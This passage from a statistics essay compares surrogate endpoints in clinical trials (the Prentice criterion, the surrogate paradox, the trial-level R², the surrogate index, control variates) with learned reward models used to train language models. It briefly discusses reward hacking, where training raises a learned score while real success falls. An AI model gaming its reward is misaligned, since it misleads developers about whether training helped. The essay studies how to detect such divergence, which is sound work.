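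Prentice doubted that many surrogates could qualify. He cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol by the end, but not the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease. Lowering a risk factor may take years to help and may never undo the earlier damage, so a given blood pressure may imply a different risk in someone who has just reached it through treatment than in someone who has always had it.

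### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

Since few surrogates capture the whole effect of a treatment, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of it they capture. Let $\Delta T$ be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, as before, and let $\Delta T_{\text{adj}}$ be the effect that remains when the analysis compares patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

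$$PE = \frac{\Delta T - \Delta T_{\text{adj}}}{\Delta T}$$

If training raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the later checkpoint's success rate is still 4 points higher than the earlier one's among responses with equal scores, then the score explains 60% of the improvement. The Prentice criterion requires it to explain 100%.

In practice, estimates of the proportion explained are often useless. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) reports estimates for replacing overall survival with progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. The estimate was 0.51 in advanced colorectal cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99, and 1.34 in advanced ovarian cancer, which would mean that the surrogate explained 134% of the treatment effect.

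Such values arise because the formula divides by $\Delta T$, which is often close to zero and uncertain. The quantity also isn't a true proportion, since the adjusted effect can exceed the total effect or have the opposite sign. If the surrogate predicts the outcome more strongly under one treatment than under the other, there is no single adjusted effect to put into the formula. For a learned reward, the division causes the most trouble when training barely improves success. Suppose training raises success by only 1 point, while success at equal scores falls by 5 points. A developer needs to know about the 5-point fall, but the formula gives a proportion explained of 6, or 600%.

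The proportion explained also combines quantities that are better kept apart. In a simple linear model, Molenberghs and colleagues show that

$$PE = \lambda\,\rho\,\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta T}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the surrogate's. The correlation describes patients, while the ratio $\Delta S/\Delta T$ describes treatments, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee a favourable ratio.

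### A perfect correlation that points the wrong way

A surrogate can get the direction of a treatment's effect wrong even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints, one from before training and one from after, on three prompts with many responses to each, and records the average learned reward and the fraction of right answers for each prompt. The fraction of right answers equals the average reward before training, but equals the average reward minus 0.30 after training. If training raises the average reward by less than 0.30, the fraction of right answers falls even though the reward rises.

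| Prompt | Score before | Success before | Score after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The score rises by 0.20 while success falls by 0.10. Within each checkpoint the correlation is exactly 1, so the scorer ranks the prompts perfectly both times. Pooling the two checkpoints doesn't reveal the problem either, since the correlation across all six pairs is still about 0.66.

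The Prentice criterion does reveal the problem, because it requires a given score to predict the same success rate before and after training. A score of 0.50 corresponded to 50% success before training but 20% afterwards. The proportion explained is 1 − 30/10 = −2, because success fell by 30 percentage points at equal scores but by only 10 points overall.

Reward hacking can cause such a shift without any change in the scorer. A developer who measures the scorer's accuracy only on the starting policy's responses won't see the shift.

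### The surrogate paradox

In the table, training improves the score, a better score goes with more success, and yet training does harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
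- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else affects both?
- Might the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

CAST illustrated direct harm, and a common cause can make cholesterol or a confident tone look more important than it is. The problem that arises when effects fall on different people is less intuitive. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a numerical example by Chen, Geng and Jia, with invented probabilities, in which a drug affects survival only by suppressing irregular heartbeats.

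| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Heartbeats suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 99% |

On average, the drug raises the chance of suppression by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises survival by 30 points. But the drug increases suppression in the larger group, who hardly need it, and reduces it in the smaller group, who depend on it, so overall survival falls by 5 points.

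The same could happen in training, with prompts in place of patients. On most prompts, the policy may already answer correctly, and training adds tidy explanations that raise the score but hardly affect success. On the remaining prompts, success may depend on careful case-by-case work, which training makes a little rarer. The average score then rises while the number of right answers falls, even if the scorer rewards exactly the right things on both kinds of prompt.

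The Prentice test would detect the problem in the invented drug trial. By the table's figures, 97% of patients whose irregular heartbeats persist survive without the drug, compared with 10% of those who take it. Among patients whose irregular heartbeats are suppressed, survival is almost equal, at 98% without the drug and 99% with it. An investigator who looked only at patients who responded well on the surrogate would miss the harm. For the same reason, a developer should check low-scoring responses as well as high-scoring ones.

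*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a criterion by Wu, He and Geng for ruling out the surrogate paradox using only observable quantities. At every surrogate value, patients on the new treatment must do at least as well as patients on the control, and under one of the treatments a better surrogate value must never go with a worse outcome. If the new treatment also shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, it can't reduce the average outcome. This criterion is less strict than the Prentice criterion because it allows patients on the new treatment to do better than their surrogate values predict. For a learned reward, the first condition requires the later checkpoint to be right at least as often as the earlier one at every score.

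That criterion needs outcomes under the new treatment, which a trial with only a surrogate does not collect. VanderWeele proposed conditions that must hold at every level of the unmeasured common causes, and nobody can verify these from data. Yin and colleagues instead combine outcomes from an earlier trial of the control treatment with surrogate results from the new trial. For a surrogate that transmits the treatment's whole effect, they calculate how large the surrogate's effect on the outcome must be to exclude the paradox. In the invented drug trial, the threshold is about 37 percentage points. The actual effect of suppression is 30 points, so their method correctly does not exclude the paradox.

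This approach requires the causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome, which fits a learned reward poorly because changing the score of a finished answer doesn't change whether the answer is right. Only properties of the response, such as the validity of a step, can lie on the causal path, and the score measures them imperfectly. The Prentice and Wu criteria are easier to apply because they require only observed scores and outcomes.

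Yin and colleagues write that the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises a surrogate that goes with better outcomes yet worsens the outcome, can occur even when the Prentice criterion holds. This is true if "goes with better outcomes" means that raising the surrogate causes better outcomes. In a linear example by Ma and colleagues, a treatment raises the surrogate by 1, and raising the surrogate by 1 improves the outcome by 1, yet the treatment worsens the outcome by 1 overall. An unmeasured common cause reverses the relation in the data, so patients with higher surrogate values do worse. Predicting the treatment's effect from this observed relation would give the correct result. If the Prentice criterion holds, the observed relation always rises, and the treatment shifts the surrogate upward throughout its range, then the average outcome cannot fall.

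A treatment can improve the average outcome and still harm individuals. Ma and colleagues construct a case that meets the Prentice criterion, in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of patients would have had a good outcome without it and have a bad one with it. Similarly, a policy's overall success rate can rise during training even though the policy no longer solves many problems it used to solve.

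### Comparing the same case under both treatments

To study such individual effects, Frangakis and Rubin introduced principal stratification in 2002. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, each patient has a potential outcome under each treatment, but investigators can observe only one. Principal stratification groups patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have under the two treatments. Comparing outcomes within a group gives a causal effect, because the group consists of the same people whichever treatment they receive. But patients on the drug may be quite different from control patients who ended up with the same surrogate value, as was true of the invented heart patients.

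A principal surrogate must satisfy causal necessity: if the treatment doesn't affect a patient's surrogate, it can't affect that patient's outcome. The Prentice criterion doesn't ensure this. But a surrogate that satisfies causal necessity may still predict the outcome poorly. Yin and colleagues cite counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim, including a surrogate that meets the principal surrogate criterion but is useless as a predictor.

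In medicine, the main obstacle is that nobody can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. A developer can come close by giving the same prompt to both checkpoints and sampling many responses from each. Causal necessity requires that average success also stay the same across the prompts whose average score did not change. If it fell, training has damaged something that the learned reward doesn't measure. Sampling noise makes it harder to tell which prompts belong in this group, but sampling more responses reduces the noise.

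### Association across patients and across trials

All these tests can be run on a single trial, and a single trial supplies only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome. It can't show whether a larger effect on the surrogate generally brings a larger effect on the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed in 2000 to combine many trials. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, their model is

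$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + \Delta S_i\, Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \nu_i + \Delta T_i\, Z_{ij} + \eta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the average levels in the control group, $\Delta S_i$ and $\Delta T_i$ are the treatment effects in that trial, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ are the patient's deviations from the group average. The model yields two measures between 0 and 1:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{corr}(\varepsilon_{ij}, \eta_{ij})^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{corr}(\Delta S_i, \Delta T_i)^2$$

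The individual-level measure shows how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. The trial-level measure, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, shows how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Its full version also uses the control group's surrogate level as a predictor. Alonso and Molenberghs (2008), in *Surrogate end points*, note that a doctor who has seen a patient's tumour shrink needs the individual-level measure, while someone testing a new drug needs the trial-level one.

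For a learned reward, a "trial" compares a training change, such as a new dataset or a different reward, with a common baseline. The individual-level measure is relevant when a developer picks the best of several responses from a fixed policy, and the trial-level measure when a developer uses the score to decide which training change to keep. Estimating the trial-level measure requires many expensive training runs. Successive checkpoints of one run are a poor substitute because they share most of their training.

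The individual-level and trial-level $R^2$ can differ in either direction. Molenberghs and colleagues give an example from age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, in which the surrogate is visual acuity after six months and the outcome is visual acuity after a year. The individual-level $R^2$ was 0.48, while the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.69. Noise in individual measurements averages out over a group, so a scorer that is unreliable on single responses might still be fairly good for comparing training changes.

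Their example from advanced colorectal cancer shows a different pattern. Doctors can record tumour response as yes or no, or in four grades from complete response to progression. The graded version predicted individual survival better (odds ratio 6.3 versus 4.7) but did worse at the trial level ($R^2$ 0.12 versus 0.38). The confidence intervals for the trial-level figures overlap widely, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the case shows that a finer score can predict individual results better without being better for judging treatments.

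### Tumours that disappear after treatment

The best-known gap between the two levels comes from early breast cancer. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and a pathologist then examines the removed tissue. If no invasive cancer remains in the breast or the nearby lymph nodes, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Doctors learn the result within months, whereas a survival trial takes years.

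The FDA set up a working group called CTNeoBC to test this surrogate. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) analysed 11,955 patients from 12 trials, of whom about 18% had a complete response. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other events at 0.48 times the rate of the others, and died at 0.36 times the rate. In triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, they died at 0.16 times the rate.

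At the trial level, by contrast, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete response did not reliably predict its effect on survival. It explained 3% of the variation in the effect on event-free survival (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%) and 24% of the variation in the effect on overall survival (0 to 70%).

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain how this can happen. Patients with a better prognosis have tumours that disappear more often, and they also live longer. The two outcomes are therefore strongly associated among patients, even if making more tumours disappear has no effect on survival. The drugs may also affect survival directly. In addition, doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours remain. If that treatment works, it reduces the survival difference between the original drugs, even when making tumours disappear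 does prolong life. A training pipeline that sends low-scoring responses to a second model for repair would blur the comparison in the same way.

The low trial-level figures don't prove that the surrogate is worthless. There were only twelve trials, they included different types of breast cancer and compared different treatments, and the interval for overall survival extends to 70%. The expected effects were also small. If 40% of patients without a complete response had an event in some period, a rate 0.48 times as high implies about 22% among patients with one. A drug that raised the complete response rate by ten percentage points would then prevent fewer than two events per hundred patients, even if complete response caused the whole difference between the groups. Cortazar and colleagues corrected for estimation error, but so few trials can't measure a relation between small effects precisely.

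The ASCO Post's *Pathologic Complete Response as Surrogate for Event-Free and Overall Survival* reports that Squifflet and colleagues also found complete response a weak surrogate in trials of drugs against HER2, a growth-promoting protein, in patients whose tumours overproduce it. Some critics had expected a better result in a more uniform group of patients like this one. The FDA still accepts complete response for accelerated approval, which is provisional, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues consider this clinically defensible but statistically ambiguous, because nobody has demonstrated an association across trials between treatment effects on complete response and treatment effects on survival.

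### Surrogates with better support

Disease-free survival after surgery has been a much better surrogate in the same HER2-positive disease. Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00) between disease-free and overall survival, from eight trials with 21,480 patients, after excluding one outlying trial. Using disease-free survival could roughly halve the length of a trial, since a fifth of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, and about 13 years pass before a fifth have died. The surrogate has a built-in advantage because death counts as an event in disease-free survival.

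Strong evidence for a surrogate can weaken over time, as it did for progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The trial-level $R^2$ was 0.98 in ten trials with 1,744 patients, run when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatment available after progression. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an $R^2$ of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68). Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because patients had a growing choice of effective treatments after progression. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) still calls this surrogate highly predictive, which fits the older result better than the newer one.

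Regulators have recently accepted minimal residual disease as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A patient is negative if sensitive tests find at most one cancer cell in 100,000. An FDA advisory committee unanimously supported the measure in 2024, according to *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*. In January 2026, the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* proposed recommendations for its use in accelerated approval. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma*, confirm a strong association among patients and a moderate one across trials.

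The evidence for residual disease as a surrogate varies by patient group. In a meta-analysis of 15,304 trial participants, *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025) found that treatments which cleared more residual disease also delayed progression more. The slope of this relation was −0.35 in newly diagnosed patients, but only −0.06 and not statistically significant in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. The relation may be weaker in the second group, or there may have been too few trials to show it. This matters because the drug iberdomide was approved in 2026 on the basis of residual disease, and EXCALIBER-RRMM, the trial that will report on survival, is in this second group.

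Many surrogates in use lack published trial-level evidence. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. In December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials after a project of more than a decade. But fluoride raised bone density while fractures increased, so even a surrogate with good trial-level support can fail for a drug that builds bone in an unusual way.

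### How large an improvement must be

Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect to interpret a new trial, because a trial-level $R^2$ doesn't directly determine what to conclude from one. Molenberghs defines this threshold as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint. Even with unlimited data, predictions remain uncertain, because a fraction $1 - R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of the variation in effects on the true endpoint is unrelated to the surrogate.

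Suppose that past training changes raised success by an average of half a point for every point of learned reward, both on a scale of 0 to 100, and that their effects on success had a standard deviation of 4 points. If $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.75, the prediction error has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{0.25} = 2$ points, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about ±3.9 points. The learned reward must then rise by at least 7.8 points for the whole interval to lie above zero. If $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is only 0.36, it must rise by about 12.5 points. With a limited number of past runs, the threshold is higher because the slope is also uncertain. If no realistic training change raises the learned reward that much, it can't replace the check even though the two are correlated.

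The calculation also assumes that the next training change resembles the earlier ones. If the earlier changes altered the data or the learning rate while the check alone supplied the reward, they show how the score moves when training doesn't optimize it. Training on the score itself is a different treatment, and the old threshold may be much too low for it.

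## When a proxy estimates an effect more precisely than the outcome does

In 1996 the statisticians Day and Duffy proposed a way to compare breast cancer screening schedules without waiting for deaths. Investigators would record features of each tumour at diagnosis, such as its size, and use survival data from earlier patients to convert those features into a probability of death. The trial would be much shorter. According to *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* (Begg and Leung, 2000), it would also yield nearly three times as much information about the effect on mortality as a trial that counted deaths. Information here is the inverse of the variance, so the trial that counted deaths would need nearly three times as many patients to be equally precise.

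If this is right, a learned reward that only predicts the check might give a more precise estimate than the check itself of whether a training change helped. Begg and Leung thought the strategy was flawed, and the dispute that followed shows where the added precision comes from.

### How a prediction can beat the outcome it predicts

Let $q_s$ be the probability of death for a tumour in category $s$, and $f_s$ the share of patients in that category. If investigators know each $q_s$ and the two screening groups are similar, Day and Duffy's variances imply

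$$\frac{\text{variance using predicted deaths}}{\text{variance using actual deaths}} \approx \frac{\sum_s q_s^2 f_s}{\sum_s q_s f_s}$$

The right-hand side is the average predicted risk of the patients who die. Suppose that 80% of patients have a risk of 0.1 and 20% have a risk of 0.5. The ratio is then 0.058/0.18, or about 0.32, so predicted deaths give 3.1 times as much information as actual deaths.

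The formula also implies, oddly, that the gain would vanish if the tumour category predicted death perfectly, because every $q_s$ would then be 0 or 1 and the ratio would be 1. Day and Duffy explained that many things besides the tumour influence whether a patient dies, and screening doesn't affect them. These other influences add random variation to the count of deaths. A predicted probability leaves that variation out, but a perfect predictor would reproduce it.

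The same holds for a learned reward. A model that scores every final answer correctly reproduces the check, including the luck in how the policy finished. A score based on an earlier point in the solution, or on features that many solutions share, leaves out some of that luck.

Begg and Leung accepted the calculation as "technically correct" but blamed the Prentice criterion, which requires the outcome to be independent of treatment given the surrogate. In a simple linear model, they found that the variance of the surrogate-based estimate is $\rho^2$ times the variance of the direct estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome. The surrogate-based estimate therefore seems to become more precise as the surrogate gets worse, and to have no error when the correlation is zero.

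Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, traced the two sets of paradoxes to different causes. Day and Duffy had compared an estimate that assumes the Prentice criterion with one that does not. Under the criterion, a tumour of a given category carries the same risk whichever screening schedule found it, so an error in estimating that risk affects both groups almost equally and mostly cancels in the comparison. The criterion also rules out any effect that bypasses the tumour category, so the data are not needed to look for one. The two estimates are equally precise if both assume the criterion or neither does, provided that the earlier trial had the same size and mix of patients.

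Begg and Leung had treated the relation between surrogate and outcome as known exactly. In practice, investigators estimate it from an earlier trial. If that trial had $M$ patients per group and the new one has $N$, and the two are otherwise alike, Baker and colleagues' formula for the variance in each group becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{N}\left[\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{N+1}{M}\right]$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the outcome. With trials of practically equal size, the bracket is 1 for any correlation, so the surrogate gains nothing. With an earlier trial ten times as large and a correlation of 0.7, the bracket is about 0.54. The surrogate then gives a more precise estimate even without the Prentice criterion.

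This second kind of gain is real but hard to obtain for a learned reward. Without the Prentice criterion, the earlier trial must have measured outcomes under both treatments, because the relation between surrogate and outcome may differ between them. A developer may have millions of checked responses from older policies but none from the policy that the next training change will produce. To apply the old relation to the new policy, the developer must assume that a given score still implies the same chance of success, which is again the Prentice criterion.

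Baker and colleagues conclude that the strategy is sound, but they caution that the old relation may not hold in a new trial and that a surrogate can't reveal harm that occurs after investigators have measured it. They think surrogates are probably worth these risks in preliminary studies.

### Bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose that, partway through a problem, half of a policy's responses reach a state from which 60% succeed, and the other half reach a state from which 40% succeed. Half succeed overall, so the check result has a variance of 0.25. A score equal to the known chance of success from each state, 0.6 or 0.4, has a variance of only 0.01. The remaining 0.24 comes from what happens after that state.

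To compare two policies, a developer samples $n$ responses from each. The difference in success rates has a variance of about $0.5/n$, and the difference in average scores has a variance of $0.02/n$, which is 25 times smaller. But suppose that the new policy also succeeds 5 percentage points more often, or less often, from both states, in a way that the score can't see. The score then misses those 5 points however many responses the developer samples. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is

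$$\text{check: } \frac{0.5}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{score: } \frac{0.02}{n} + 0.05^2$$

The two are equal at $n = 0.48/0.0025 = 192$. Taking square roots gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Responses per policy | Typical error of the check | Typical error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 192 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

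With fewer than about 190 responses per policy, the biased score estimates the effect more accurately than the outcome does. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias of 1 point would raise it to 4,800 responses and a bias of 10 points would lower it to 48.

Training as a whole resembles the lower rows of the table more than the size of one group suggests. A group of sixteen responses to one prompt is far below most such thresholds, which seems to favour the score, but training consists of hundreds of updates. Random errors partly cancel across updates, while a scoring error that always rewards the same habit shifts the policy in the same direction each time.

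### Nine years of employment from six quarters

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) test this kind of estimate on a job training programme. They combine several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome, called the surrogate index. An experiment records the treatment and the early measurements, while a second dataset records the early measurements and the final outcome but need not record any treatment. They use the second dataset to estimate the index, which is the expected final outcome given the early measurements and each person's background. They then use the treatment's effect on the average index as an estimate of its effect on the outcome. Developers do much the same when they train a scorer on checked responses and apply it to a new policy.

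The method rests on three assumptions:

- Among people with the same background, treatment is as good as random.
- The Prentice criterion holds in the experiment.
- The samples are comparable, meaning that the same early measurements and background imply the same expected outcome in both datasets.

Earlier work had usually left comparability unstated. For a learned reward, comparability means that a score predicts success as well on the new policy's responses as it did on the responses the scorer learned from.

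Athey and colleagues applied the method to GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomized trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Without using these long-term results, the researchers built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. Based on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The programme's average effect on employment over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstates the nine-year effect because the benefit faded later.

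The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year experiment. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors in their abstract, although their main table implies a reduction of about half, from 1.2 points for the experiment to 0.6 for the index. Much of the gain comes from the Prentice criterion. They calculate that, with six quarters of surrogates, the best attainable standard error is a third as large if the criterion is known to hold.

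The researchers could test the assumptions because they had the long-term results. With six quarters of data, the remaining effect of treatment at equal surrogate values was 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, so there is no sign that the Prentice criterion fails. Comparability did fail, since employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside among people with the same early measurements and background, a difference roughly three standard errors from zero. The estimate still came close to the true effect, but one programme is not enough to tell how often the method will work elsewhere. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

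They also derive how far the index goes wrong when an assumption fails. Leaving out background characteristics, the part of the effect that a failure of the Prentice criterion hides is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, d(S)\;\frac{r(S)\,(1-r(S))}{r\,(1-r)} \right]$$

Here $d(S)$ is the difference in expected outcome between treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value, $r(S)$ is the share of people with that value who received the treatment, and $r$ is the share who received it overall. If it is hard to tell from the score which policy wrote a response, the fraction is close to 1, and the hidden effect is the average gap in success at equal scores. In the two-state example, it equals the 5 points that the score missed. If similar training changes have never produced a gap of more than 2 points, and the next one doesn't either, this error can't exceed 2 points.

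Without such a limit, the data don't establish even the direction of the programme's effect. When Athey and colleagues dropped the Prentice criterion and used only the fact that a person is either employed or not, the effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and +12.4 points. When they kept the criterion but dropped comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4.

Using several surrogates together can reduce the bias. Athey and colleagues describe a company that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. A misleading advertisement attracts more clicks without creating interest in the product, so clicks alone would overstate its value. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably reveal some of the problem. A scorer can similarly overstate an improvement when training finds a new way to raise the score. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation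 with before-and-after data* (2026) describes this risk in medicine, where researchers already use AI predictions as surrogate outcomes, because the requirements for accurate prediction differ from those for a valid surrogate.

### When every outcome is already known

In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, Kallus and Mao (2020) do not require surrogates to meet the Prentice criterion. They ask how much surrogates can help when investigators know the final outcome for some patients and the surrogate for all of them. For each combination of data, they calculate the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can reach in large samples.

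The surrogate makes the estimated effect more precise only if investigators measure it in some patients whose outcomes they don't know. The gain grows with the share of outcomes that are missing and with how much of the outcome's variation the surrogate predicts beyond what patients' characteristics before treatment already predict.

A surrogate can't improve on a patient's known outcome unless investigators assume something about how the two are related. When an outcome is missing, investigators can learn the relation from patients with known outcomes and use the surrogate to estimate the missing outcome. This works only if the patients with known outcomes are representative once investigators account for what they have observed. In Kallus and Mao's example, researchers ask everyone in a study whether they smoke but test the saliva of only some. They may deliberately test more of those who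 deny smoking, as long as the analysis accounts for that choice.

Kallus and Mao also remark that assuming the Prentice criterion would not improve precision further, even where the criterion holds. This conflicts with a formula from Athey and colleagues for how much precision the assumption adds, and the two-state example supports the formula. If the states are equally common under both policies and every response has a check result, assuming the criterion reduces the variance by a factor of 25. Kallus and Mao's main result does not depend on this remark.

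### Correcting a proxy with a few checked outcomes

Statisticians have a simple method for using a proxy without trusting it. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one they want to estimate and whose own average they know or can estimate cheaply. Suppose that a developer samples $n$ responses and checks them, and samples $N$ more and only scores them. The success rate can then be estimated as

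$$\hat\mu = \bar V_{\text{checked}} + \beta\left(\bar S_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar S_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

where $\bar V$ is an average check result, $\bar S$ an average score, and $\beta$ a weight. Say that 52 of 100 checked responses are right and their average score is 0.60, while 900 unchecked responses have an average score of 0.56. The checked responses evidently happened to be somewhat better than usual. With $\beta = 0.9$, the corrected estimate is $0.52 + 0.9 \times (0.56 - 0.60) = 0.484$. The scorer overrates the checked responses by 8 points, but this doesn't bias the result, because the same overrating appears in both averages of $S$ and cancels on average.

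Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, derive the best weight and the variance that it gives:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the check result and $\rho$ is its correlation with the score. With $\rho = 0.7$ and nine unchecked responses for every checked one, the factor in brackets is $1 - 0.49 \times 0.9 = 0.559$, so each check gives as much precision as about 1.8 checks without the score. With no unchecked responses, $N$ is zero, so the factor is 1 and the score adds no precision. This is a simple case of Kallus and Mao's result.

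In the example with two states, the score's squared correlation with the check is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. By the formula, using the score reduces the variance by 3.6% when a tenth of the responses are checked. The 25-fold gain came almost entirely from assuming that no part of the effect bypassed the score.

Researchers who use language models as judges have a closely related method, called prediction-powered inference. Its simplest version, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses, takes the judge's average verdict on a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller set that people have also labelled. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends this as an alternative to the usual approach of building less biased judges.

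The simplest version can do worse than ignoring the judge, because it gives the correction its full weight no matter how poor the judge is. Suppose half of all answers are right, people check 100 answers, and the judge alone grades another 900. The analysis of noisy judges gives the variance of the simple version, and the control-variate formula gives the variance with the best weight. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

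| Judge's accuracy | Human labels only | Full weight on the correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The best weight for a useless judge is zero. In practice, developers must estimate the weight. Ciosek and colleagues note that estimating it from the same batch it corrects can introduce bias, so they estimate it from earlier batches.

Choosing which items to check can also add precision. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) gives each item its own probability of being checked, which depends mainly on how uncertain the prediction is. If an item is checked, the method divides the correction by that probability. For example, a response with a score of 0.8 and a one-in-four chance of a check counts as 0.8 if nobody checks it. If a check finds it wrong, it counts as $0.8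 - 0.8/0.25 = -2.4$. Over many such wrong responses, the average is zero, which is their true score. Ma and Candès compared how common an enlarged heart was in chest X-rays of patients above and below 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the images, their method was nearly as precise as random labelling with three times as many labels.

### When checking is cheap and when it is expensive

For language models, the case for a corrected proxy depends on costs, because an unchecked response still has to be generated. If scoring is free, the formula implies that unchecked responses are worth adding only when

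$$\frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{cost of generating a response}} > \frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}$$

The right-hand side is 1.04 at a correlation of 0.7 and 24 for the score with a squared correlation of 0.04. Checking a number against a reference answer or running fast tests on code takes almost no compute compared with generating thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a developer who can generate another response can also grade it.

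A proxy is more useful when checking a response is expensive, such as when an expert has to grade a proof or a laboratory has to test a molecule. Suppose a check costs a hundred times as much as a response, and the correlation between the proxy and the outcome is 0.7. The best mix then has about nine unchecked responses for each checked one. It reaches a given precision for about 39% less money than checking every response.

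Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study training under such a limit. They say training on substitute labels alone is prone to collapse. Their method obtains true labels for a small, selected set of samples and uses substitute labels for the rest, and they report more stable training and better performance across several domains and model sizes. This supports spending a limited budget on checks, although mixing true and substitute labels, unlike using a control variate, doesn't guarantee an unbiased update.

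### Less noise in the policy gradient

A training update needs the direction that raises the success rate, and the same correction applies to it. In the simplest policy gradient, each checked response contributes its check result times the gradient of its log-probability, $V\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The learned reward supplies a cheap imitation, $S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, for checked and unchecked responses alike:

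$$\hat g = \overline{V\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}_{\,\text{checked}} + \beta\left(\overline{S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}_{\,\text{unchecked}} - \overline{S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta}_{\,\text{checked}}\right)$$

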